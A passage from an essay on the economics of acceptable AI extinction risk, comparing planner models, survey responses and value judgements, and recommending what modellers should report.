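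| Curvature γ | Acceptable risk | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if that value were six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

The acceptable risk falls so steeply mainly because of how they measure utility. They set it at zero for a person who consumes the bare minimum needed to survive and, unlike Jones, don't adjust it to match what people pay for safety. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, a figure that would make more sense as an amount in dollars than as a multiple. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth 430 years of consumption. At the average consumption in Jones's paper, that is about $17 million, compared with his $250,000, or about six years of consumption. Replacing 430 with six and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from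 0.28% to 16%.

Half of SARA's respondents did not refuse a 1% risk, which is more than three times the planner's 0.28%. The model should give way here too, this time because it contradicts the choices people make about dangerous work, which are the best evidence economists have on this point.

One passage in the paper gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, evidently by mistake. Few readers would notice, since hardly anyone has a sense of which figure is more reasonable. This is a weakness of using the public as a check, because people can recognise that a 33% risk is outrageous but can't recognise a hundredfold error in a very small one.

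Growiec and Prettner also calculate what their planner would pay to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later. With γ fixed at 1, the answer for this same risk ranges from 12% to 98% of all consumption every year, depending on the growth rate (varied from 5% to 40%) and the discount rate (varied from 0.2% to 5%). Even 12% supports their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but the range is too wide for a finance minister to use in setting a budget.

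### What a modeller should report

Anyone who puts a survey answer into a model should print the full question, including the benefits and event it described and the period or decision it covered. A reader who sees only "the public accepts 1%" can't tell what people would have got in return, or whether the question was about extinction. The modeller should also say who answered, and what happened to the answers of people who didn't know or who objected to the question.

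The result also depends on how the modeller combines the answers, and on whether she does so before or after converting them to γ. For the five people whose limits were 0, 0.01%, 1%, 5% and 20%, averaging the limits and then converting the average with the formula for unlimited consumption gives a γ of about 4. Converting each limit first and then averaging gives infinity, because a limit of zero converts to an infinite γ. The median gives 17.5 in either order.

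Finally, she should give the results under rival value judgements. The table does this for the gamble on unlimited consumption with γ = 2. Where later generations count, it uses Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future people.

| Value judgement | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 14% |
| Later generations count equally, and only AI would make them rich | 14% |
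| Later generations count equally, and would become just as rich without AI | About one in nine million |
| Humanity's survival is worth 93 to each person, as in the earlier example | 1% |
| Everyone at risk must consent | Zero, if anyone refuses |

The second and third rows differ by a factor of more than a million, although they give later generations the same weight. The difference comes from a forecast about whether those generations would become rich without AI, so the modeller should report that forecast next to the value judgement it affects.
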